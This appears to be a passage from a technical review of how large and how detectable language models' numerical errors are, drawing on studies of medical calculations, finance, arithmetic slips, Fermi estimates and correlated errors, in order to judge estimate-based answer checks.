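Medical calculations show the same pattern when a model writes code. A typical task gives the model a note about a patient and asks for a standard score or rate, so the model must choose the formula, find the right values in the note and do the arithmetic. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) counted the errors that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, made on 940 such tasks. A language model sorted the errors by type, and one answer could contain several errors.

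| Type of error | Reasoning in text | With code | With code and the right formula supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 74 |
| Wrong formula | 757 | 776 | 170 |
| Wrong value taken from the note | 301 | 416 | 237 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 83 |

Code removed nearly four-fifths of the arithmetic errors but almost none of the wrong formulas. A newer system in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) generates a calculator for each task. Of its remaining errors, 80 came from extracting the inputs and 66 from the generated calculator, including its rules for units, rounding and dates.

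On harder mathematics, running code seems to change how models reason. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, gave seven models 1,000 competition problems, with and without a Python interpreter. The interpreter raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. GPT-5, acting as judge, found fewer arithmetic errors in the solutions written with code but more logical errors, unsupported assumptions and invalid strategies. In one solution, the model searched numerically for the minimum of an expression instead of deriving it.

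Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had the judge rate only solutions with correct final answers, so their result concerns flawed reasoning behind correct numbers. An estimate check tests only the final number, so it can't find such flaws, and flagging one of these answers would count as a false alarm. The medical tests contain similar cases. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6% when Wang and colleagues graded every step instead of accepting any final answer within 5%.

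### How far off are wrong answers?

Predicting a detection rate requires knowing how the ratio of the computed answer to the true value is distributed across a model's wrong answers. Nobody appears to have published this for multi-step word problems. Researchers usually sort errors by cause, which is a poor guide to their size. For example, *FinChain* (2025), a test of financial calculations, puts unit and precision errors in one category, which affected between 1.5% and 6% of 200 sampled questions, depending on the model. A unit error can make an answer wrong by a factor of a thousand, but in the category's example from GPT-5-mini, the model rounded a customer's 175.5 credits down to 175 and calculated a rebate of $355.25 instead of $356.27.

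There is better evidence on size for a few particular kinds of mistake.

### Slips by powers of ten

The clearest figures come from *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), which tested whether models give the same answer when a quantity appears in a different form. After allowing for differences in format, 301 errors in unit conversion remained. Of these, 265 were wrong by an exact power of ten:

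| Factor | Errors |
|---|---|
| 10 | 96 |
| 100 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 99 |
| Other powers of ten, or not a power of ten | 36 |

A check with α at 50% would catch nearly all of the 265 if the estimates were sensible and didn't repeat the mistake. But the test was designed to cause trouble with units and notation, so the proportion can't be applied to ordinary problems.

Errors of this kind occur in financial work. In an example from *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (2026), a model found the right revenue figure in a company's accounts but ignored the words "in millions", so its answer was wrong by a factor of 1,000. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) describes a small model that reported working capital of −1,936.82 instead of −19,368.16, in units of 10,000 yuan. The other two figures for that year were also about ten times too small. The passages describing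 these errors don't say how often they occur. For word problems set in different cultures, *Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025) found that unit and currency errors were at most 8.7% of any model's errors, while calculation and reasoning mistakes were over 80%.

A program can also create a scale error by misreading a correct answer. Many of the models in *Same Quantity, Different Answer* wrote results in forms such as 1.494 × 10^4 liters. Strict automatic scoring accepted 0.5% to 35% of these answers, depending on the model, although 89% to 99.6% had the right value. An estimate check that read only the 1.494 would raise a false alarm even if the estimate was accurate.

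Runaway calculations are just as easy to catch. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), phi-2, a small older model, had to calculate the cost of hiring a car for six hours. One hour is free, the first paid hour costs $13, and each hour after that costs twice as much. The natural reading gives 13 + 4 × 26, or $117. The model kept doubling the price every hour, to $52 and then $104, which would total $403 over the five paid hours. The paper describes other solutions that got stuck in similar loops and often ended in unreasonably high answers.

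### Near misses

Many serious errors are much smaller. The Cockcroft-Gault formula, a standard estimate of kidney function, multiplies 140 minus the patient's age by their weight in kilograms, then divides by 72 times the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, in milligrams per decilitre. For women, the result is multiplied by 0.85. A hypothetical 60-year-old woman who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine level of 134 micromoles per litre, or about 1.52 milligrams per decilitre, should have a result of 43.6.

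Wang and colleagues list two mistakes that would affect this calculation. One is to treat 134 micromoles per litre as 134 milligrams per decilitre, which gives 0.5. Comparing that with an estimate of 40 catches the error. The other is to forget the factor of 0.85, which gives 51.3. This is 18% too high, almost exactly the size of error that a 50% band is least likely to flag.

Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more near misses in the same medical problems. When a model worked with decimals, exponents and logarithms, its answers often fell just outside the 5% margin for a correct answer. Models also took values from the wrong hospital visit or used a different version of a formula. These mistakes could change the answer by almost any amount, but two versions of a formula for the same quantity will often give similar results.

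Krohn-Grimberghe also found over 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators, and they show that the size of an error has little to do with its cause. One calculator converted fentanyl patches to an equivalent dose of morphine with a factor of 0.13 instead of 2.4, about 18 times too low. Another had a molecular weight with two digits swapped, 548.66 instead of 584.66, only 6% too low. Each error was a single wrong number in otherwise working software, but a rough estimate could reveal only the first.

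In finance, looking up the wrong figure often produces a near miss. Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, asked AI systems for single figures from a financial database and classified 501 of their errors. The system had the wrong period in 43% of these errors, the wrong data series in 17%, and the wrong sign in 7%. One question asked for the low end of a quarterly revenue forecast from Domo, a software company. The right figure was $56.5 million, but a common error was to retrieve a later forecast of $60 million, which is 6% too high. A wrong sign is easy to catch if the estimate has the right one. Mistaking a quarter for a whole year would also usually stand out, since the figures often differ by a factor of about four. However, these tasks involve no calculation, and a model can't estimate a company's revenue by rounding numbers in the question.

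### Wrong digits

When a language model does its own arithmetic, the size of an error depends on which digit is wrong. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong totals had a single wrong digit, often not the last. For a sum whose total is 833, they say a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. Even 633 is only 24% too low, so with α at 50% it would pass the check even if the estimate were perfect.

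Frontier models still make mistakes when they add very long numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) traces most of these mistakes to two causes, which together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One is misalignment, where the model shifts one of the numbers sideways before adding. The other is a wrong carry in a borderline case, such as carrying a 1 when two digits add up to 9. For example, the correct answer to 452 + 343 is 795. Shifting the first number by one place gives 4,520 + 343, or 4,863, which any reasonable estimate would catch. A wrong carry from the tens gives 895, which is 13% too high and would usually pass. In longer numbers, most wrong carries would change the total by far less.

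Some errors fall very close to the edge of the band. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), models had to count items. Once the lists became too long for Gemini 3.7 Flash to count reliably, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. If the true count is 297 and the model answers 197, a perfect estimate would barely flag the error with α at 50%, because the band around that answer goes up to 295.5. If the true count were 310 and the model answered 210, the band would go up to 315 and the error would pass.

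### Misread word problems

None of this directly measures translation errors in word problems, which Piehl and colleagues expect to make the answer significantly wrong. Shrestha and colleagues print a few logical errors in full, which allows a small test of that expectation. All of them come from problems with numbers in the millions. The last column uses the model from earlier, with α at 50% and a standard deviation of 0.3.

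| What the model did | Answer as a multiple of the true value | Flagged by a perfect estimate? | Chance of a flag with a rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out the baby clothes that a friend had given | 0.72 | No | 40% |
| Added tadpoles that had hidden instead of subtracting them | 8.2 | Yes | Nearly 100% |
| Used the price of two pairs of heels as the price difference | 1.38 | No | 12% |
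| Took the difference between two ages as one person's age | 0.75 | No | 35% |

A perfect estimate would catch only one of the four. In a fifth example, the model never produced a number, so there would be nothing to compare with the estimate.

The printed solution to the problem about ages also contains a subtraction error, giving 2,112,084 − 1,922,674 as 1,919,410 instead of 189,410. With correct arithmetic, the misreading would have produced a total of 4,141,597, or 0.53 times the true value. A perfect estimate would flag that total, and a rough one would have a 78% chance of doing so. As with the monthly rail pass, the arithmetic error happened to bring the wrong answer closer to the right one.

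Shrestha and colleagues chose these examples to show different kinds of mistake, so the examples can't show how often errors are large or small. They do show that clearly misreading a problem can still produce an answer within 40% of the correct one. For instance, leaving one item out of a sum lowers the total only by that item's share.

Measuring the sizes of the errors properly wouldn't require new experiments, only dividing each wrong answer by the matching right one. Kim and Huang have published the expected value for each of their 7,000 responses, along with the value extracted from the response where there was one. For word problems, it would be useful to compare the right answers with the results of the programs that Shrestha and colleagues generated from faulty reasoning, because running the program removes the arithmetic errors and leaves the effect of the misreading.

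## How accurate models' rough estimates are

The tolerance-band calculations assumed that about two-thirds of estimates fall between 0.74 and 1.35 times the true value. Whether models are this accurate depends largely on whether the problem gives them the numbers, as school word problems do, or requires them to guess, as Fermi problems usually do.

To check a word problem by estimation, a model mostly needs to approximate from the numbers given. But the most detailed measurements of error in models' estimates come from general-knowledge questions. The main tests that supply the numbers are multiple-choice, so they record which option a model picked but not how far off its own estimate was.

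### Approximating from given numbers

*StreetMath* (Tseng, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested five small models on 1,000 questions about everyday sums, such as shopping totals, discounts, taxes, unit prices and tips. The questions ask "about how much" something costs, and the instructions encourage estimation and discourage exact calculation. Each question has four options: the exact value, a good approximation within 20% of it, a value 60% to 90% off, and a value more than 150% off. For a 20% tip on a $61 bill, the exact value is $12.20, and rounding the bill to $60 gives a good approximation of $12. The other two options might be $20 and $35.

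Only the good approximation counts as correct, but exact calculation was the most common result for every model. The paper's overall totals disagree with its breakdown by topic for three models, so the table shows both figures where they differ.

| Model | Exact | Good approximation | At least 60% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 514 or 806 | 445 or 185 | 41 or 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 637 or 362 | 151 or 229 | 212 or 409 |
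| Dream 7B | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 469 or 448 | 177 or 154 | 153 or 181 |
| Mamba-GPT 3B | 459 | 174 | 364 |

About 200 of Falcon-Mamba's answers fit none of the categories.

Tseng and colleagues report that when a model gave an approximation, it had typically worked out the exact value first and then rounded it. The two EVoSS estimates that Piehl and colleagues printed were also complete solutions. Such an estimate may well be accurate, but it can go wrong wherever an ordinary solution can.

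The last column of the table roughly indicates how many false alarms to expect. With α at 50%, a right answer passes if the estimate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times its value, a range that includes the exact and good options but not the other two. A check that used these answers as its estimates would therefore flag 1% to 4% of right answers with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 21% to 41% with the thinking version, and 36% with Mamba-GPT. The model of estimation error in the previous section gave about 10%, which is within the range for these models but too low for the thinking version and Mamba-GPT.

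These rates are only a rough guide. A model that works out $16 for the tip has to pick one of the four options, so its answer doesn't show how far off it was. The models are also very small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Still, the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, which reasons at length before answering, was badly off more often than the ordinary version. It also wrote nearly twice as much, averaging 228 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question compared with 125.

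### Shortcuts

In *SenseMath*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models detect when the numbers in a problem allow a shortcut, such as calculating 98 × 34 as 100 × 34 minus 2 × 34. They generated 4,800 multiple-choice problems from 400 templates, using numbers of 2, 4, 8 and 16 digits. At each length, one version has a clean shortcut, one has a shortcut that only partly helps, and one has none.

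When simply asked to reason step by step, the five models used a shortcut on 20% to 39% of the four-digit problems that had a clean one. When the prompt asked for easy calculations, number sense and estimation, they used one on 68% to 86%. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Clean shortcut, 4 digits | Clean shortcut, 8 digits | No shortcut, 4 digits | No shortcut, 8 digits |
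|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +8 | +15 | +7 | +18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +6 | +7 | −2 | +7 |
| Qwen3-30B | +5 | +17 | 0 | +5 |
| Qwen3-8B | −2 | 0 | −12 | −7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 |

Zhuang and colleagues report a largest gain of 15 points and a largest loss of 12 on problems without a shortcut. Their full results include slightly larger changes, namely the 17-point gain above and a 16-point loss for Qwen3-8B on 16-digit problems. The weaker models tried to use shortcuts whether or not a problem had one. After the change of prompt, Qwen3-8B tried them on 86% of the four-digit problems that had a clean shortcut and 88% of those that had none.

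At eight digits, GPT-4.1-mini gained more on problems without a shortcut than on problems with one, so shortcuts can't fully explain the gain. Perhaps asking for easy calculations also kept its solutions shorter, which left fewer chances for errors.

These results are only limited evidence about rough estimation, because the answer options are usually too close together to tell apart with an estimate. For 98 × 34, the options are 3,322, 3,332, 3,342 and 3,352. Rounding 98 to 100 gives 3,400, which is within about 2% of the right answer, 3,332, but closest to the wrong option 3,352. The shortcut works only if the model then corrects exactly for the rounding.

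A problem with no shortcut can still be easy to estimate. Zhuang and colleagues explain that rounding 5,374 × 2,169 to 5,400 × 2,200 isn't a shortcut, because the new multiplication is about as hard. But rounding to 5,000 × 2,000 gives 10 million, which is only 14% below the exact product and close enough for an estimate check. So the losses on problems without a shortcut show that some models get exact answers wrong when told to estimate, but not that the estimates would have been too poor to use in a check.

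Individual examples show how rounding can go wrong. Zhuang and colleagues prompted the models to write problems in which rounding to a power of ten would help. Qwen3-8B produced 2,500 × 4,000, with the explanation that both numbers are close to 10,000. Rounding both to 10,000 gives 100 million, ten times the right answer. GPT-4.1-mini produced 1,980 × 2,050 and gave the answer as exactly 4,000,000, which is a close estimate of the actual product, 4,059,000.

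These models mostly couldn't predict when their shortcuts were safe. GPT-4o-mini answered yes every time it was asked whether a problem could be solved much faster with mental arithmetic or a clever observation. Llama 3.1 8B did best on problems without a shortcut, but it correctly answered no on only 21% of them.

### Estimating from general knowledge

Estimates from general knowledge are much less accurate, at least from small models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi questions. The questions come from realFP, a set of real-world estimation problems that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. The true answers range from very small fractions to very large numbers, and half lie between about 60 and 40,000,000.

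An estimate counted as having the right order of magnitude if it was within a factor of about 3.2 of the true answer. The models achieved this on 12% to 34% of the questions and were off by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63%. The median error in the table is the factor by which a typical estimate was too high or too low.

| Model | Right order of magnitude | More than 100 times off | Median error |
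|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 34% | 31% | 9 times |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28% | 34% | 12 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 40% | 25 times |
| Qwen3 8B | 19% | 42% | 38 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 63% | 760 times |

Estimates like these would be too inaccurate to use with the tolerance bands in EVoSS. Even with gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate of the 15 models, a logarithmic band that accepted any answer within a factor of nine of the estimate would flag about half of the correct answers.

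The test conditions made the task harder than necessary. The models have between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off their thinking modes. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning but required each model to write its final answer before any of the factors behind it. Some of the measured error also comes from mistakes in the answer key. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 questions on which the models agreed with each other but not with the key, and the models were right on all four whose values could be checked independently. But removing all 29 only lowers the median error across all the models from a factor of about 72 to 61.

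A better prompt made the estimates slightly more accurate. Six models answered the questions with two prompts, one of which told them to break the quantity into a few factors, give each a round value with its unit, and keep track of the powers of ten. That prompt reduced the average error by a fifth of an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.6.

Estimates got worse in another experiment, where a model listed the factors and ordinary software multiplied them. The share of answers more than 100 times off rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Fortuna and Bertalanič attribute this to the models choosing the wrong factors, since the product of several wrong factors can be further from the truth than a single bad guess. Exact arithmetic can't correct a wrong set-up, which is also a limitation of symbolic solvers.

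### Small numbers too high, large numbers too low

All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. For most of them, the switch from overestimating to underestimating came somewhere near a million, with a median of about 2 million. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a straight line to each model's errors on a logarithmic scale. The line's slope shows how strongly the model's estimates are pulled towards the middle. The table converts two of these lines into ordinary numbers.

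| Model | When the true answer is 1,000 | When the true answer is 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | About 6 times too high | About 5 times too low |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 20 times too high | About 39 times too low |

If a check used such estimates and the right answer were 1,000, the estimate would usually be too high, so the check would tend to flag the right answer and might pass an answer of several thousand.

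Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a correction for the trend on nine-tenths of the questions and applied it to the rest, but it reduced a typical model's error by only 2.7%. Most of the error is specific to each question, and much of it recurs every time a model answers that question. A correction based only on the estimate also makes the same adjustment to a small quantity that the model has overestimated and a larger one that it has estimated correctly, if the two estimates are equal.

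None of this shows that models make the same mistake when the problem supplies the numbers. Someone who has no idea how many piano tuners there are in Chicago has good reason to guess a middling number, but rounding 19 × 2.85 involves no such uncertainty.

### Newer and larger models

Results for the strongest models of 2026 are scarce. Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026) describes a run in May 2026 in which an unnamed "frontier LLM" answered all 557 questions in the same set and showed its reasoning. An exact answer scores 1, and the score falls by a third of a point for each factor of ten by which the answer is off, down to zero. The median score was 0.737, so the typical answer was off by a factor of about six.

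This is only modestly better than the factor of nine for gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model that had to answer before reasoning. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Fortuna and Bertalanič left out 28 of the questions. Sentinel also warns that some reference answers are wrong and some questions are ambiguous. These flaws would matter more for a strong model, because they limit how well even a perfect estimator could score. The average score was highest (0.671) for answers between 1 and 1,000, where the answers to many school word problems fall, and lowest (0.391) for answers below 1.

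In one worked example, a model reasoned sensibly throughout, but its final estimate was about six times too low. Sentinel (2026) asked the model, again unnamed, what fraction of the Grand Canyon a year's worth of the world's concrete would fill. The model first put annual concrete production at 4 to 5 billion tonnes, which is roughly the figure for cement, only one ingredient of concrete. It then worked out the canyon's volume from its length, width and depth, allowed for its sloping sides, and got very close to the official figure of 4.17 trillion cubic metres. A word problem would state the amount of concrete, so the model would not have to recall it.

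Reasoning models do better on quantities that vary less. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, asked six models to estimate 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. They calculated the true values from large datasets and combined conditions at random so that models were unlikely to have seen the answers. They compared each estimate with an average based on a few records drawn from the same group.

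Overall, the models' estimates were about as accurate as estimates from five records. OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than a five-record estimate on 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the company finance statistics and 37% of the salary statistics. Against 30-record estimates, the figures were 38%, 51% and 9%. The finance figure barely changed, perhaps because a few companies raise enormous sums, which makes even a 30-record average unreliable. Renda and colleagues also found that a model's confidence was a poor predictor of its accuracy.

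### Asking for a range

If a model's stated uncertainty were accurate, the model could supply its own tolerance band. A system would ask it for a range that almost certainly contains the answer and flag any computed answer outside that range. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested such ranges from small commercial models on Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. The models' 99% confidence ranges contained the official answer only 65% of the time on average. A check that relied on these ranges would flag about a third of right answers on similar questions.

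Asking GPT-4o-mini for more certainty hardly changed how often its ranges contained the official answer. They contained it 63% of the time when the model was supposed to be 90% sure, 59% at 95%, and 64% at 99%.

Some of the misses may be due to errors in the official answers. For a sample question about how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, the official answer is 10^13. The state covers about 119,000 square kilometres, or 1.19 × 10^11 square metres. A penny is 19 millimetres across, so in a square grid each one takes up about 0.00036 square metres. That makes roughly 3.3 × 10^14 pennies, over 30 times the official answer. A model that gave a narrow range around the right number would have been scored as a miss.

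Epstein and colleagues used questions with known answers to widen the model's ranges. They measured how far each known answer fell outside the model's range, found the margin that would have covered 99% of them, and added it to both ends of every later range. The new ranges contained the official answer close to 99% of the time. Widening the ranges doesn't make the estimates more accurate, and it would let more errors through.

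A developer could choose α in the same way, by collecting a model's estimates for a few hundred solved problems, measuring how far they fall from the right answers, and picking the narrowest band that keeps false alarms at an acceptable rate. Those problems would have to resemble the ones the check will be used on. This would also measure how far off models' rough estimates are on multi-step word problems when the model can choose any number as its estimate, which published research does not seem to have done.

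### Information about size inside a model

There is also evidence from inside models, where some of the processing seems to track the approximate size of a number. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, and worked out which ones influence each other.

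Researchers found that a language model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. In the approximate path, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

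The approximate path therefore has to be accurate to within about 5, or the model will arrive at 85 or 105. A larger error would change the answer by a multiple of ten and leave the last digit right. Levy and Geva found that most of Llama 3 8B's addition mistakes were multiples of 10 or 100, which would fit a similar mechanism, although that is a different model and its problems involved adding more numbers.

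Lindsey and colleagues also tested some of the features by changing them. The last-digit feature for 6 plus 9 is active in some surprising places, including a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model is about to write the year 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998, so the last-digit path does affect the output, at least in that case. They caution that they study a simplified copy of the model, and that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

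A model can also hold information about the size of a number before it writes any digits. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama 2 7B a series of numbers to continue. This model writes numbers one digit at a time, so the text doesn't show whether a number is 85 or 8,500 until the number ends. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the coming number's power of ten from the model's internal activity, and it was over 90% accurate.

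On series with values between −1 and 1, the probe predicted the model's average output much more accurately than the series' average or last value did, so the probe wasn't just repeating the size of the earlier numbers. A second set of probes could predict how much the model's answers would vary if it continued the same series many times.

However, this probe is unsuitable as an estimate check because its target is the number the model will write, right or wrong. If the model is about to write 541.50 instead of 54.15, a perfect probe would predict a number in the hundreds, which agrees with the error. Probes that detect arithmetic errors have a different target because their training data includes the right answers.

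### Does an estimate take a different path?

In the addition study, both paths were active when the model produced a single exact answer, and Lindsey and colleagues did not ask for an estimate. The study therefore doesn't show that a model has a separate faculty for estimating, or that asking for an estimate makes it use the approximate path alone. When a model writes "roughly $50", the number might come from the approximate path, from an exact calculation that it then rounded, or from something else. The StreetMath results suggest that rounding an exact result is common, at least in small models.

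The model's own account can't settle the matter either. When asked how it had got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the traced features showed no sign of it. A model's explanation that it rounded prices before adding them may be equally unreliable. Rounding that it writes out step by step is better evidence, because the later steps can at least use the earlier ones.

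Tseng and colleagues offer some more direct evidence that models handle exact arithmetic and approximation separately. They removed parameters from their five models, keeping those that seemed most important for other tasks. Removing even a small fraction brought accuracy on the GSM8K word problems close to zero, while StreetMath scores mostly held steady or improved. They conclude that exact arithmetic depends on a small, fragile set of parameters, and approximation on a broader, more robust one.

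This is hard to accept as it stands because StreetMath counts choosing the exact value as a failure, so a model that loses the ability to calculate exactly can improve its score without getting any better at estimating. Picking options at random would score 25%. Going by the overall totals, four of the five models scored below that before any removal, and Dream 7B scored zero. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the only model that started well above 25%, was also the exception whose score did not hold up. The damaged models kept most of their performance on tests of general knowledge and reading, so they weren't guessing at everything. But showing that they could still estimate would require measuring how far off their own numbers were.

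A better test would be to trace a model while it estimates the answer to a word problem, then disable the features for exact digits and see whether it still gives a similar estimate. If it did, the model would have some ability to approximate without calculating exactly.

Even that would leave out the step where translation errors arise. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model has to select addition, and the numbers to add, before any of the addition features can operate. A model that averaged the two pipes' filling times would get 6 hours by either path.

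## How independent the estimate is of the answer it checks

An estimate that repeats the mistake behind a wrong answer will usually agree with it, so the check passes the answer. Let q be the share of wrong answers that come from a mistake the estimate repeats, and let d be the share of the remaining wrong answers that the check catches. If repeated mistakes always pass, the detection rate is

(1 − q) × d.

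When d is 0.8 and q is 0.5, the detection rate is 0.4. More accurate estimates or a better choice of α can raise d, but the detection rate cannot exceed 1 − q.

The formula leaves out some lucky flags. An estimate that repeats a mistake is still rough, so it sometimes falls outside the tolerance band by chance. This should happen about as often as with right answers, because in both cases the estimate and the computed answer aim at the same number. With f for the false-alarm rate, the detection rate becomes (1 − q)d + qf, which exceeds the false-alarm rate by

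(1 − q) × (d − f).

This excess makes a flag informative, and a q of 0.5 halves it. The table assumes that the pipeline gets 90% of answers right, d is 0.8 and the false-alarm rate is 10%.

| q | Detection rate, (1 − q)d | Detection rate with lucky flags | Wrong answers among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 2.4% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 62.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 45% | 6.4% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 27.5% | 8.2% |
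| 1 | 0% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the answers that pass are wrong as often as they were before the check.

The value of q also depends on which errors the precise pipeline makes. A confusing sentence can mislead the estimate as well as the equations, but an error in a long multiplication probably won't recur when the model rounds the numbers. In the tests by Shrestha and colleagues, logical errors made up 31% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors on large numbers and 96% on small ones. If an estimate repeated half the logical errors and none of the others, q would be about 0.15 on large numbers and 0.48 on small ones. A symbolic solver also raises q, because it removes arithmetic errors, which an estimate is unlikely to repeat.

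### Thirty answers from one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how much of a model's error recurs from one attempt to the next. Each of their 15 models answered each Fermi question about 350 times. They expressed every error as a power of ten, so an answer 100 times too high has an error of 2, and split it into three parts:

e = μ + c + u.

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the further error that all its answers to one question share, and u is the part of the error that varies between those answers. Suppose the true value is 1,000 and a model answers 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000. On a log10 scale, the errors are 1, 1.3 and 1.6. The shared part, μ + c, is 1.3, and the varying parts are −0.3, 0 and 0.3. Averaging the errors cancels the varying parts and leaves an answer of 20,000, which is 20 times too high.

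If A is the variance of c across questions and B is the average variance of u, the common share of the variance is

ρ = A / (A + B).

Across the 15 models, the median correlation (ρ) between errors in a model's answers to the same question was 0.906. In terms of squared error, N answers are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so at the median ρ, thirty answers are worth about 1.1. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined thirty answers, the average error fell by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. It would have fallen by 74% to 79% if the answers to each question had scattered around the truth instead of around a shared wrong value.

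Letting copies of a model confer didn't help much either. Over three rounds of debate, the copies saw one another's answers and revised their own. The spread of their answers shrank by 93%, but the variance of the part common to all the answers changed by less than 1%. In a second set of runs, copies that revised their answers without seeing any others gained at least as much accuracy as copies that debated.

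An estimate check can miss an error when a model's wrong answers agree with each other. The middle half of five answers to the same question typically spanned a factor of only about 1.6, while the typical answer was wrong by a factor of about 72. If one of these answers were the computed result and another the estimate, they would often be close to each other but far from the truth.

### When the problem supplies the numbers

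The figure of 0.906 can't be used as q because it is a share of variance, not of wrong answers, and questions with enormous errors contribute most of the variance. It also reflects gaps in knowledge, which affect every attempt a model makes. When a problem supplies its numbers, this large source of common error is gone and misreadings remain, which may be much rarer or much less consistent. The common share was already lower, at 0.763, on 15 questions about how many objects a container holds. On those questions, one model reduced its error by 21.7% by combining thirty answers.

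*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) provides the closest published stand-in for q on problems that supply their own numbers. Two Qwen3 models answered each problem eight times with reasoning mode on and eight times with it off. For every problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers picked at random were the same. For example, if five of eight attempts at the pipes problem are wrong, giving 6, 6, 6, 5 and 12 hours, three of the ten possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.3.

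The table gives the averages for three sets of competition mathematics without answer options.

| Problem set | 8B model, reasoning off | 8B model, reasoning on | 32B model, reasoning off | 32B model, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| AIME | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |

The jump to 59% rests on very few problems, but the rate rose with reasoning in every comparison, including four on multiple-choice sets. It also rose when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Reasoning also made errors rarer. On MATH-500, the smaller model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 problems with reasoning off and to 25 with it on. An estimate check on a strong reasoning model may therefore face a higher q, because a second attempt is more likely to repeat an error, and a larger proportion of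 false flags, because there are fewer errors to catch.

These percentages cover only pairs in which both attempts were wrong. A second attempt sometimes succeeds, so q would be lower. If 80% of second attempts were wrong after a wrong first one, and 50% of those pairs matched, q would be 0.4. But Althoubi counted only identical answers, and a tolerance band also passes different wrong answers that are close to each other, which would raise q. Both attempts were also full solutions, so the percentages don't measure how often an estimate would match a wrong solution.

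### Estimates from a different model

Taking the estimate from a different model might lower q, but models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

| Collection of results | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
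|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

These figures can be compared by assuming that two models share a mistake some of the time and otherwise choose among the wrong options at random. Under that assumption, they share a mistake about 40% of the time on Helm and 34% on HuggingFace. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company, and also between accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. Multiple-choice questions probably overstate the problem, because question writers choose wrong options to be tempting. Word problems don't list wrong options, but some wrong answers are still tempting, such as a simple average of two filling times.

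Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They looked for trivia and science questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its default response and in all 15 further samples. Larger models made about as many of these errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, although they made fewer other errors. But when Qwen2.5 14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases.

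The two results are compatible because they cover different cases. Kim and colleagues counted only cases where both models were wrong. Tan and colleagues started from one model's errors and included cases where the other model was right or gave varying answers, which is closer to what happens when one model checks another. Their result better supports using a second model, though it comes from one pair of models and from questions without calculations.

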